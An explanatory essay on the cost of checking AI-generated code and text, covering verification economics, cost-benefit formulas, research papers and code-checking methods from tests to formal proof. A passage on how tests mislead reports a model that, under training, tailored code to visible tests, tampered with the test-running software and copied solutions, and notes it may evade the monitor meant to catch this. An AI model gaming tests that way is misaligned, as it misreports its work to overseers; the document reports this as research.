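# The cost of checking AI-generated code and text, and when to restrict tools whose outputs cannot be checked

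## What it means to check an AI output

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce code and prose in seconds. Some of this output is wrong, and the wrong parts tend to look much like the right ones, so anyone who means to rely on it has to find out whether it is correct. The amount of work this takes depends heavily on the task.

A programmer who asks an AI system for a function that sorts a list of numbers can easily test it without reading the code. A short script can generate several thousand random lists, run the function on each, and confirm that the result is in ascending order and contains exactly the numbers that went in. This takes seconds on a laptop. The test can miss bugs because it only samples the possible lists. TimSort, the default sorting method in Java, Android and Python, was running on billions of devices when Stijn de Gouw and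 Frank de Boer tried to prove mathematically that it was correct and failed because the code had a bug. The paper *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) gives the conditions under which the bug crashes the program, and a repaired version that performs as well. For most purposes, though, a few thousand random tests are enough.

Suppose a lawyer asks the same system for a legal memo, and the memo cites twenty cases. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Nadia Hicks (2026) sorts the possible mistakes by what catches them. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a public database of court records. A lookup in that database will expose a case that does not exist. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a decision, will show whether a real case has been overturned. Someone has to read the case to check whether it supports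 the point for which the memo cites it, and only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that the memo has given away a good argument.

The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) had to do this kind of reading for a motion about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the sides obtain evidence from each other. One case the motion relied on was real but had nothing to do with discovery. Another was real but did not contain the sentence the motion quoted from it, and the judge could not find that sentence in any other case, in Delaware or elsewhere. Doing this for twenty citations takes a lot of reading. Many people evidently skip even the lookup. Hicks cites the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI had made up. More than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

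The sorting script also finishes at a definite point, while the lawyer can always read another case or reread the same one more carefully. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article carried by the Kansas Press Association, the cognitive engineer Karen Feigh argues that checking typically has no clear end. People who make something generally know when it is done or good enough, but a person checking it cannot tell in advance whether it contains a mistake, what the mistake would look like, or where to search for it.

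### Verification, validation and audit

A firm that says it has "checked" an AI tool may mean verification, validation or an audit. Verification means finding out, before anyone uses a particular output, such as a function or a memo, whether it is correct and fit for its purpose. Validation means testing whether the system performs well on average in its intended use. For example, a law firm might give an AI system two hundred old research questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. An audit takes place after an output has been used. The auditor uses whatever records survive, such as the prompt, the model version, the documents it retrieved and the name of the person who approved the result, to work out how the output was produced and whether it was correct.

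None of these can replace another. If the law firm's trial comes out at 95 percent, that may be a good reason to buy the system, but the firm still won't know which memos fall in the other 5 percent. A lawyer who verifies one memo line by line learns very little about the next. Complete records can show exactly how a false citation reached a judge, but only after the judge has read it. The programmer with the sorting function may not need records at all, because the tests work equally well however the model produced the code.

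Standards bodies define the terms a little differently. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. Verification establishes that a product meets its specification, and validation establishes that it meets the requirements of its intended use. A function that sorts numbers correctly, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the shop that ordered it needed its invoices sorted by date. Someone checking a single output has to consider both, so the everyday meaning of verification should include "fit for its purpose". NIST also warns that findings about AI systems will often be probabilities, and that they go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. The definitions are still unsettled. When NIST published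 a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it listed the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification first among the matters for comment.

### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

Checking work often takes far less time than doing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives a more extreme example. Recovering two primes of a thousand digits each from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second. Cook concludes that an unreliable AI system is acceptable where checking its answers is far easier than producing them.

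Other tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means adding them again, and that following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

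Wei also claims that a layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, though building it takes engineers years. This is true of the parts that a visitor can see, but not of whether the site stores passwords safely. A task may therefore be easy to check in one respect and hard in another.

Wei lists five conditions that make checking easy. The table applies them to the sorting function and the memo.

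| Condition | Sorting function | Legal memo |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good answer is | Yes | Yes for whether a case exists; lawyers may disagree about whether an argument is strong |
| Fast: checking an answer takes seconds | Yes | Only for the citation lookup |
| Scalable: many answers can go through the check at once | Yes | Only for the citation lookup |
| Low noise: the result of the check follows real quality closely | Mostly; rare inputs can slip past the tests | Poorly for the lookup, better for a careful reading |
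| Continuous reward: the check can rank answers from worse to better | Partly, by the share of tests passed | Only through a lawyer's judgment |

Wei wrote the list with AI training in mind, and the fifth condition matters less to a user who only wants to know whether to accept an answer. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out answers and learns from their scores, so tasks that can be scored quickly and accurately are good to train on. Wei infers that AI will become much better at tasks that are easy to check than at other tasks. If so, AI systems will be weakest at the tasks where users are least able to catch mistakes.

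Preparation can change whether a task meets the conditions. Reading code is tedious, but a programmer who has already written a thorough set of test cases can check any number of candidate programs against them, just as an examiner with an answer key can mark a mathematics paper without solving it. Matthias Fahn and Jin Li recommend that software teams reorganise their work to put effort into specifications and tests instead of line-by-line reading. Somebody still has to write the tests, so the preparation is worthwhile when many outputs go through the same check, but helps less with a one-off memo.

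### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people generalise too freely from cases like the sudoku. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the habit to the study of NP in computer science. NP is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a proposed solution. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no quick method of finding a solution, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture implies only that where checking is easy, it is easier than producing, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim".

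Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they finish instead of running forever. Such a program is easy to write, since a single line that prints a word will do. But no algorithm can correctly check, for every program, whether it halts.

A commenter replied that a buyer does not have to judge every program. A buyer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one that measures 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a finer ruler. Likewise, a buyer who cannot tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does. Another commenter added that the seller should supply a proof with the program, and that the buyer should return any proof that is too hard to follow. The factoring example shows how much a proof can help, since confirming that a huge number is the product of two primes is very hard from the number alone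 but quick when the primes are supplied too.

Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases does not help against an adversary, who will look for a case that the buyer does not doubt. On this view, reviewing scientific papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The first commenter conceded that confirming the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, but noted that a specific flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. That is true, but many buyers need more. As another commenter objected, a buyer who fixes each flaw that is found still has no assurance that none remain.

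In a 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth no longer assumed an adversary and argued against the view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth argues that most household goods are worse than they need to be in ways buyers never notice, so buyers don't complain and makers have no reason to improve them. One commenter noted that a reviewer who is unsure about an output can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the risk comes from outputs the reviewer is wrongly sure about. The commenter expected these to be rare with a good reviewer.

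Errors that are hard to spot are probably more common in some tasks than in others. Legal writing gives some reason for worry. Hicks reports tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These errors can look like ordinary legal prose, and they can occur without an adversary.

Asking again also gives the tool more chances to get a wrong answer past the check, which the exchange leaves out. Suppose a tool gets one answer in ten right, and the buyer's check passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. Out of a hundred attempts, the buyer correctly rejects 81 wrong answers but accepts nine others along with the ten right ones, so nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong.

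### When a tool is unverifiable

The residual error rate is the share of outputs that still contain a consequential error after checking. A tool is unverifiable for a given use when no affordable check made in time keeps this rate within what the use tolerates. Whether a tool is unverifiable therefore depends on who uses it and for what. If two memos in a hundred still misstate a case after a quick check, that rate is acceptable for a student preparing for a seminar but probably not for a lawyer filing in a custody dispute. The lawyer may be able to afford a slower check that lowers the rate. A parent without a lawyer may not be able to, in which case the tool is unverifiable for that parent.

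Sometimes an output cannot be checked in time. A doctor with a patient in the room cannot wait years for a trial of the bison diet. Waiting does not always help, either. A comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that gets a single launch. When the launch fails, the worker who built the backup connector still cannot tell whether the connector was at fault.

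A check may also need expertise that the user lacks and cannot easily get. According to Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, such a user does not know what a good answer would look like and does not recognise a failure after it has happened. Most of the court decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. Explanations from the AI system may not make up for the missing expertise. Feigh cites a study in which AI reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones.

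In other cases the reasons or records are missing, as when an answer comes with no sources or a figure with no calculation. Scientific papers can have the same defect. Another example from the comments on Wentworth's follow-up is a paper claiming that a certain protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of invented data or abused statistics, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is correct. Users of an AI system can seldom recover the missing information by inspecting the model because, as NIST observes, the complexity of large models makes individual outputs hard to trace. The remedy is to ask for the sources and the working along with the answer.

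Finally, a good check may exist but take more effort than the output is worth. A business that has outsourced part of an app could in principle have a machine prove that the code does what the business wants. It would first have to state what it wants in a formal language, which can take as much work as writing the code. In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to speed up work where errors have minor consequences and outputs are easy to test. Where mistakes have serious consequences and correctness is hard to observe, he argues, the bottleneck moves from doing the work to certifying it. A user in that position may be better off writing the code or text by hand.

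## What a check costs and when it pays

Anyone with a task that an AI system could do has three options: use the output unchecked, check the output before using it, or do the work by hand. Simple algebra shows which option costs least.

Let p be the chance that an output contains a consequential error, and let d, the detection rate, be the share of these errors that a check catches. Generating an output costs g, checking it costs v, and repairing a caught error costs r. If nobody catches the error and someone relies on the output, the loss is L.

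Unchecked use costs g every time, and the loss L follows in a share p of cases. The average cost is

g + pL

A user who checks pays g and v every time. If there is an error, the user either catches it and pays r, or misses it and suffers L. The average cost is

g + v + p[dr + (1 − d)L]

People make mistakes too. If work by hand costs h and contains a consequential error with probability p_h, its average cost is

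h + p_h × L

Checking makes a difference only in the share pd of cases where there is an error and the check catches it. In those cases the user pays r instead of L. So checking is cheaper than unchecked use when

v < pd(L − r)

### A worked case

The following figures for a short report are invented. Generating the report with AI costs $1, checking it costs $40, and repairing an error costs $50. Serious errors appear in 10 percent of AI-written reports, and the check catches 70 percent of these errors. Writing the report by hand costs $100, and 2 percent of handwritten reports contain a serious error.

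| Loss from a missed error | Unchecked | Checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | **$51** | $59.50 | $110 |
| $5,000 | $501 | **$194.50** | $200 |
| $50,000 | $5,001 | $1,544.50 | **$1,100** |

Checking becomes cheaper than unchecked use once a missed error costs more than about $621. Above $5,550, work by hand is cheaper still.

At very high stakes, the cost of the work hardly matters, and the better option is the one with the lower residual error rate. That rate is p(1 − d), or 3 percent here, for the checked AI report and p_h, or 2 percent, for the report written by hand. The check would have to catch more than 80 percent of errors for the AI report to have the lower rate.

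But someone could also check the report written by hand. If the same $40 check catches 70 percent of its errors too, the average cost at a loss of $50,000 falls from $1,100 to about $441. When both kinds of work get an equally good check and the stakes are very high, the AI system is worth using only if it makes fewer errors than the person.

Small differences in skill can change the best choice. When the loss is $5,000, a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors should use the AI system, but one who catches 68 percent should write the report by hand, because the lower catch rate raises the cost of checked use to $204.40. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that such abrupt switches also occur in a more general model, where workers choose how hard to check and may fail when they redo the task.

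A check is worth less when another one follows it. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) describes a system in which an AI reviewer reads proposed code changes before automated tests run. The reviewer added 5.6 seconds on average to each good change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time only if more than about 39 percent of changes were faulty. The threshold is this high because a fault the reviewer misses still has to get past the tests, so missing it mainly wastes a test run.

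### What the formula assumes

The formula leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly rejects a share f of good outputs, and reworking each one costs r, then checking costs an extra (1 − p)fr per output. In the worked case, a false alarm rate of 10 percent adds $4.50 per report. The added cost could be higher if the rework turned a right answer into a wrong one.

Even checks against an answer key can be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from financial services. One answer in the key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers, while a third made the same mistake as the key and looked perfect. The study's automated checks all passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

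The formula also works best when errors are independent. Suppose a firm issues a thousand reports a year with a residual error rate of 3 percent. If the errors are independent, the firm can plan for about thirty faulty reports a year. If they all come from one hidden fault, it may have several years with none and then one with hundreds. The average is the same, but a bad year could bankrupt the firm. Independence also matters when adding a second check. Two independent checks that each catch 70 percent of errors will catch 91 percent between them, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing.

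The loss from a missed error is often the hardest number to estimate. Suppose 99 out of 100 missed errors cost $500 each and the other costs $1 million. The average loss is about $10,500, so doing the task by hand is the cheapest option in the worked example. But nearly every error the user sees will cost $500, which makes unchecked use look like the right choice.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests working out how large a loss would change the decision, then letting users judge whether their own loss is larger. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes (ten hours) to fix. This helps when the user can at least say whether a fix would take longer than that.

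The person deciding whether to check may not bear the whole loss. Suppose a missed error costs the firm $5,000, but the employee who let it through loses only the equivalent of $500 and also has to do the checking. The employee is better off skipping the check, which costs the firm an average of $501 instead of $194.50. Huang and colleagues show that, for this reason, an institution can get worse results from some workers after introducing AI, even if the workers judge the AI's reliability correctly.

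People can also be wrong about p. If the loss from an error is $5,000, a user who thinks that 1 percent of reports contain an error when 10 percent do will value the check at about $35 and decide that $40 is too much. Lijo tested this mistake on an AI reviewer that checked briefs another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5 percent of briefs kept a wrong figure. No briefs did when Lijo gave it the true rate. The experiment involved no people, but people who trust a tool too much have the same reason to check less.

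Finally, p can change while the check stays the same. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study AI systems that search for new knowledge and keep whatever passes a check. If a check passes every valid result and 1 percent of invalid ones, most of the results it passes are good when one candidate in ten is valid and new. Once the easy discoveries run out and only one candidate in a thousand is valid and new, the same check passes about ten bad results for every good one.

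### How long to keep checking

So far v and d have been fixed, but a reviewer can usually catch more errors by looking for longer. The extra effort is worthwhile if it costs less than the extra loss it prevents. In the worked case with a loss of $5,000, raising the detection rate from 70 to 90 percent is worth up to $99 per report. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to each other. It adds that checking the material an agent receives doesn't prevent the errors the agent then makes, so even a perfect check of that material may be worth little.

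Lijo uses a model from search theory to work out when a reviewer should stop. The longer the reviewer looks, the smaller the chance that an undiscovered error remains, and the less another minute of checking is worth. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and wastes 600 minutes if missed. The reviewer should stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

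This stopping point is the same for good and bad tools. If 10 percent of a tool's drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about twelve minutes on each draft. If 1 percent do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts still contain an error afterwards. In this model, a better tool saves time but does not reduce the number of errors that get through, until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce that number. The exact result depends on how quickly the chance of finding an error falls off, and Lijo finds that the residual error rate changes under other assumptions.

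A user has to check many drafts to establish that a tool's output no longer needs checking. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, they would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind of work and find no errors.

Checking also limits how much time even a perfect tool can save. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI compared AI models with professionals on tasks that took an expert about seven hours on average. Reviewing an output took 109 minutes on average. Lijo calculates from the study's figures that review time alone limits the speedup from GPT-5, a leading model at the time, to 3.6 times. When experts also redid the work that failed review, the speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Work from newer models will need less redoing, but the speedup cannot exceed the limit unless experts review faster or review only some outputs.

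### Why some tasks cost more to check

An objective standard makes checking faster and more accurate. If an AI system copies a management fee from a fund document, a clerk can find the same line and compare. Ahuja found that all four models extracted such fields without error. Accuracy fell to 89 percent for sorting clients into regulatory categories and to 80 percent for reconciling a closing balance with a list of transactions. The documents for these tasks were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so accuracy in real work would probably be lower. Ahuja argues that field extraction can be worth automating even if a person checks every field, but that work requiring judgement may not be, because checking it takes nearly as long as making the decision.

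Longer outputs take longer to check, and a few errors are easy to miss in a long document. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer must check to be 80 percent sure that a document is reliable, assuming that half of all documents are reliable and the rest contain two false claims each. The reviewer must check five claims in a document of ten, and forty in a document of eighty. Asking for a shorter answer may therefore be the easiest way to reduce the work of checking.

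How much work a check takes depends on the output's form as well as its length. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), Ma points out that prose hides how an argument fits together. Each reader who checks a scientific paper carefully has to repeat the work of finding its main claims, matching each one to its evidence and working out what the author left unstated.

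Tasks that require expertise cost more per hour to check, and a cheaper reviewer will miss more. Delayed feedback also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A programmer who misses a bug may learn of it from a failed test within seconds, and will know to look for that kind of bug next time. An adviser who recommends a merger may wait years to find out whether it was a good idea, and even then other causes may explain the result.

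Reversibility mainly affects L, but it can provide another check. A software company can release a change to a few users, watch what happens and withdraw it if something breaks, whereas a surgeon cannot undo an operation.

The table shows how these factors combine in five kinds of work.

| Task | What the checker can compare it with | What makes checking costly | When a missed error shows | Can the user undo it? |
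|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field extraction | The source document | Very little, unless the document is long or badly scanned | Often within days, when two records disagree | Usually |
| Code | Tests and a specification | Expert reading of whatever the tests leave out, such as security | Seconds for a failed test, years for a rare bug | Usually for the program, but not for leaked data |
| Legal brief | Court records for the citations; nothing definite for the quality of the argument | A lawyer must read the cases and know the client | Weeks or months, when the other side or the judge replies | Partly; a correction may come too late |
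| Clinical summary | The patient's full record | Spotting an omission means reading the record that the summary was meant to replace | Hours to years | Yes for the text, not always for the treatment |
| Strategic advice | Other experts' opinions | Experts are scarce and may disagree | Years, if ever | Often only at great expense |

### The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The model gives every task two costs. The cost of automating it is the task's complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost of verifying the result is

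wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The cost of a check depends on the wage of the expert who does it and on how long it takes to find out whether the output is right. Experience reduces the cost because an experienced checker can often foresee how something will turn out, but experienced people also charge more. If doubling the experience would halve the cost at the same wage, but the wage triples, the check costs 50% more.

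A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than paying a person. Automation is safe if the firm's checking budget also covers the cost of verifying the task. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". People keep doing the tasks that are not cheaper to automate. As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate, but the number that firms can afford to verify depends on human experts and grows slowly, if at all.

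It may even shrink, because experts learn by doing routine work when they are young, and AI is taking over some of that work. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Existing experts' corrections also become training data that helps automate their own field.

Firms still have a reason to use AI in the risk zone because they keep the savings while customers or the public bear part of the loss, much like the employee who skips the $40 check. A firm that invests in checking also pays the full cost of methods and safety knowledge that its competitors can use. In the model, stronger liability makes a firm willing to spend more on checking. The model therefore predicts that experts will still find work as checkers in fields such as healthcare and finance, where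 failures are expensive for the firm responsible.

### Does checking stay expensive?

The model's conclusion depends on verification costs falling more slowly than automation costs. For several reasons, this may not be true everywhere.

One problem is that the formula makes the cost of verification proportional to the feedback delay, which overstates the cost of any check that does not have to wait for the outcome. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that an expert who approves something remains responsible for it until the truth comes out. That is reasonable for a venture capital investment, but a lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists, even if the court will not rule for a year.

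Checking may not have to grow with the amount of work that AI does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who lets AI carry out several steps in a row and reviews only the last. Suppose an analyst has AI fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, each review takes 30 minutes, and each step succeeds 90 percent of the time. Reviewing every step, and repeating those that fail, takes 100 minutes on average. Reviewing only the report, and repeating the whole chain when it fails, takes about 41. If each step succeeds only half the time, reviewing only the report takes longer, at 240 minutes against 180.

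This saving depends on the analyst being able to tell from the report that an earlier step went wrong. If the AI fetched last year's data by mistake, the report may still look good. Demirer and colleagues also assume that the steps fail independently. Their argument is strongest where the final product reveals earlier mistakes, as when a program fails to run.

The biggest doubt is whether AI will make checking cheaper too. For simple code changes it already has, at least in price. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), 270 AI reviews of proposed code fixes cost $23.30 with Anthropic's Opus model (about nine cents each), $8.77 with Sonnet and $1.23 with Haiku, not counting the rented computers.

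A check this cheap is worth adding if it catches even a small share of errors and raises few false alarms, but it may still be a bad replacement for a person. In the worked case with a loss of $5,000, a nine-cent check would have to catch about 62 percent of errors to beat the $40 human check, which catches 70 percent. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI checkers create false confidence because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. They assume this in their model, and experiments are needed to measure how often it happens.

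Checking may also fall behind the volume of output, even if each check becomes cheaper. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who can ignore, check or trust a scientific paper. Suppose a correct paper is worth $1,000 to a reader, a wrong one does $2,000 of damage, and a check costs $200. The reader should ignore papers with less than a 20 percent chance of being correct, trust those with at least a 90 percent chance, and check the rest. If a check costs $500, only papers with a 50 to 75 percent chance of being correct are worth checking.

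In Kuhle's model, authors produce more papers when writing takes less effort. These papers compete for the same readers, so a reader gives up more by checking any one of them. Readers check a wider range of authors only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. If AI cuts the effort of writing by 90 percent, it has to cut the effort of checking by more than 90 percent. The model therefore supports Catalini and colleagues if the effort of writing falls faster, and predicts the opposite if the effort of checking does.

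Ma doubts that better AI will be enough, partly because careless authors and paper mills can keep using worse systems, and partly because one system can produce many papers at once while each still needs its own check. Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, listing its claims, evidence and assumptions and showing how they connect. Preparing one takes expert work, but every reader benefits. If a blueprint saved each reader $20 worth of checking, it would justify spending up to $1,000 to prepare one for a paper with fifty readers, but only $20 for a memo with one reader.

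## Ways to check code, from tests to formal proof

Software teams had many ways to catch mistakes before AI began writing code, and they use mostly the same ones on AI-written changes. They usually run the quick, automatic checks first, so that people read only the changes that pass.

Suppose an online shop asks an AI system for code that lists each customer's invoices by date, oldest first, and the AI writes about forty lines. The costs below are rough estimates for a change of that size.

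### From specification to rollback

The programmer starts by writing down what the change should do, which is to show each of the customer's invoices once, in order of issue date. This takes perhaps ten minutes and settles questions that would take a lot of work to settle later, such as whether "date" means the date of issue or of payment. The written description cannot cover requirements that nobody has thought of. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that people often cannot state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. The team, which builds Alibaba's AI models, also found coding tasks with instructions of only a few words, or with references to private chats that the AI could not read.

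The programmer also asks for only this change, not a redesign of the page. Keeping a change small takes little planning, and a reader is more likely to notice a stray line among forty than among four thousand, though the small size does not itself find errors. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of AI agents' attempts to speed up slow programs, found that projects more often accepted small fixes that removed code than large additions. It did not test whether shrinking a fix improves its chances of being accepted.

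Next, a compiler translates the code into a form the computer can run, and a type checker confirms that each operation receives the right kind of data. This takes seconds or minutes of computer time and catches misspelled names, missing inputs and attempts to compare a date with a price. But suppose the shop stores its dates as text, such as "15/11/2026", and the AI's code sorts them as text. The code compiles because comparing two pieces of text is allowed, but "02/12/2026" sorts before "15/11/2026", so a December invoice appears above a November one.

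A test runs the code on an example and compares the result with the expected one. A test with one invoice from each month exposes the mistake, while a test with three November invoices does not. Writing a few tests takes minutes to hours. Running them usually takes seconds, though large organisations can have test suites too slow to run in full on every change (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*).

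Static analysis tools search code for known bad patterns without running it. They take seconds, and might catch AI code that builds a database query from whatever a visitor types, which could let an attacker read other people's invoices. They cannot check whether the invoices are in the order the shop wants. Their warnings also help only if somebody acts on them. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-written changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does. Projects accepted 73.5 percent of them. Many of the accepted changes introduced new code-quality warnings, often while removing old ones, and some introduced security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

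Then somebody who knows the code reads the change. This person may remember that the accounts department uses the same list and expects the newest invoice first, which no test covers. Reviewers get tired and miss things, and Jarmak warns that they may never see the decisions that carried the most risk. Their time usually makes this the most expensive check, even if an AI reviewer has read the change first.

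The shop can then release the change to 1 percent of its customers and watch for crashes and complaints. Real customers have data that nobody thought to test, such as an invoice with no date. But a rare fault will probably not show up in the trial. If the shop has 50,000 customers and the fault affects one in 10,000, there is a 95 percent chance that it affects none of the 500 customers in the trial. A staged release also delays the full release by a few days and does some harm to whoever meets a fault first.

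If something goes wrong, the shop can roll back to the old version, which takes minutes if it has prepared. Rollback does not detect errors or undo what the faulty version has already done, such as sending payment reminders to the wrong people. It can also fail. Jarmak describes a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data.

### How tests mislead

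Tests run automatically and take little effort, but they are a poor way to judge a change when the same AI system writes both the code and the tests. If the AI wrongly takes "date" to mean the date of payment, it will sort the invoices by payment date and write a test that expects that order, so the test will pass. A person can prevent this by writing the expected results, or at least by reading them, which is usually quicker than reading the code.

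Some AI-written tests hardly check anything. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, examined 86,156 changes that five AI coding agents had made to test files, and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2 percent of them. A test with no explicit check passes unless the code crashes. Banik classified the changes by their wording, so the figure does not measure how many bugs the tests would miss. Still, the finding shows that the number of test files is a poor guide to how well an AI has tested its work.

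One precaution that takes little effort is to run a new test on the old code. A test meant to show that a bug is gone should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. The Qwen Team applied this rule to every set of tests it used for training. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that for 17 of 28 accepted fixes to slow code, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests may show that the fix broke nothing, but they are not evidence that it made the program faster. When the researchers measured the speed of 30 accepted fixes, 18 delivered the improvement and nine had no significant effect or made things worse.

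Tests also tend to cover the inputs their author had in mind, such as the three November invoices. In *Merged, Not Measured*, about a third of the speed tests used a toy workload. A page that loads quickly with ten invoices may take a minute with 100,000. Random inputs help, as they did with the sorting function at the start, because they include cases nobody would have thought to write down.

An AI system can also pass a test without doing the task. The crudest way is to recognise the test's three invoices and return them in the expected order. The Qwen Team studied this in a model it was training to fix bugs, which earned a reward each time its code passed the tests. An automated review found that the model tailored its code to tests it could see in 30 percent of attempts, and interfered with the software that ran the tests in 8 percent. The team had already closed some loopholes, and these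 attempts passed less often than average. In another 4 percent, the model found a copy of the solution, and 72 percent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 percent overall.

The team then trained the model with and without a monitor that penalised such shortcuts, and compared the results on three collections of bug-fixing tasks. Without the monitor, the model passed the tests in about 69 percent of attempts, but 29 of those 69 percentage points came from attempts in which it took a shortcut. With the monitor, it passed in 61 percent of attempts, almost all of them without a detected shortcut. Test results alone would therefore have favoured the model that took more shortcuts. A copied fix may be good code, but a new bug has no existing fix to copy. The gain from monitoring may be smaller than it looks, because the team used the monitor both to train the model and to measure the result,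 and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor does not recognise.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI found that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change rather than to accept every correct solution. The Qwen Team found tests that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake.

### Code that passes but does not belong

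Code that legitimately passes good tests may still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers, the people who decide what joins its shared code. It may duplicate an existing function or make the next change harder. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tries to measure this. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of open-source projects write the marking criteria, which cover design and thoroughness as well as correctness. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5 percent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8 percent. A solution earns partial marks for meeting some of the criteria and none if it fails an essential one, so the top score does not mean that maintainers would accept 45.5 percent of the changes. Cognition also chose larger tasks than in the previous version, on which Opus 5.5 scored 54.6 percent. Cognition reports that models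 still have trouble working out what the user wants and respecting unstated constraints.

Counting the AI-written changes that real projects reject is a poor substitute, because projects reject changes for many reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes. Of these, 17.3 percent had sat inactive for a long time, and 5.9 percent had been replaced by another change. Faulty work was only the second most common kind of reason. Acceptance is not a reliable sign of quality either, since some accepted performance fixes did not improve performance.

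### Proving that code is correct

A test checks a program on one input, and even a million random tests leave most inputs untried. Formal verification covers every input. A person writes a precise specification, a person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that the program always satisfies it, and a computer checks every step of the proof.

For a program that sorts numbers, the specification needs two clauses:

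- Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
- Each number occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

The proof for a simple sorting program works by induction. Suppose the program takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place in a list that is already in order. The list starts empty, so it starts in order. Each insertion adds the new number, keeps all the others, and leaves the list in order. The result is therefore correct after any number of insertions, whatever the numbers are.

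The proof shows only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. If the programmer forgets the second clause, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list is in order. Some plausible versions of the clause are also too weak. The table shows what can happen to the list 3, 1, 1, 2.

| What the specification requires besides order | A program that satisfies it | Its output |
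|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| The same length, and only numbers from the input | Repeat the smallest number | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every number from the input, and no others | Sort and drop the repeats | 1, 2, 3 |
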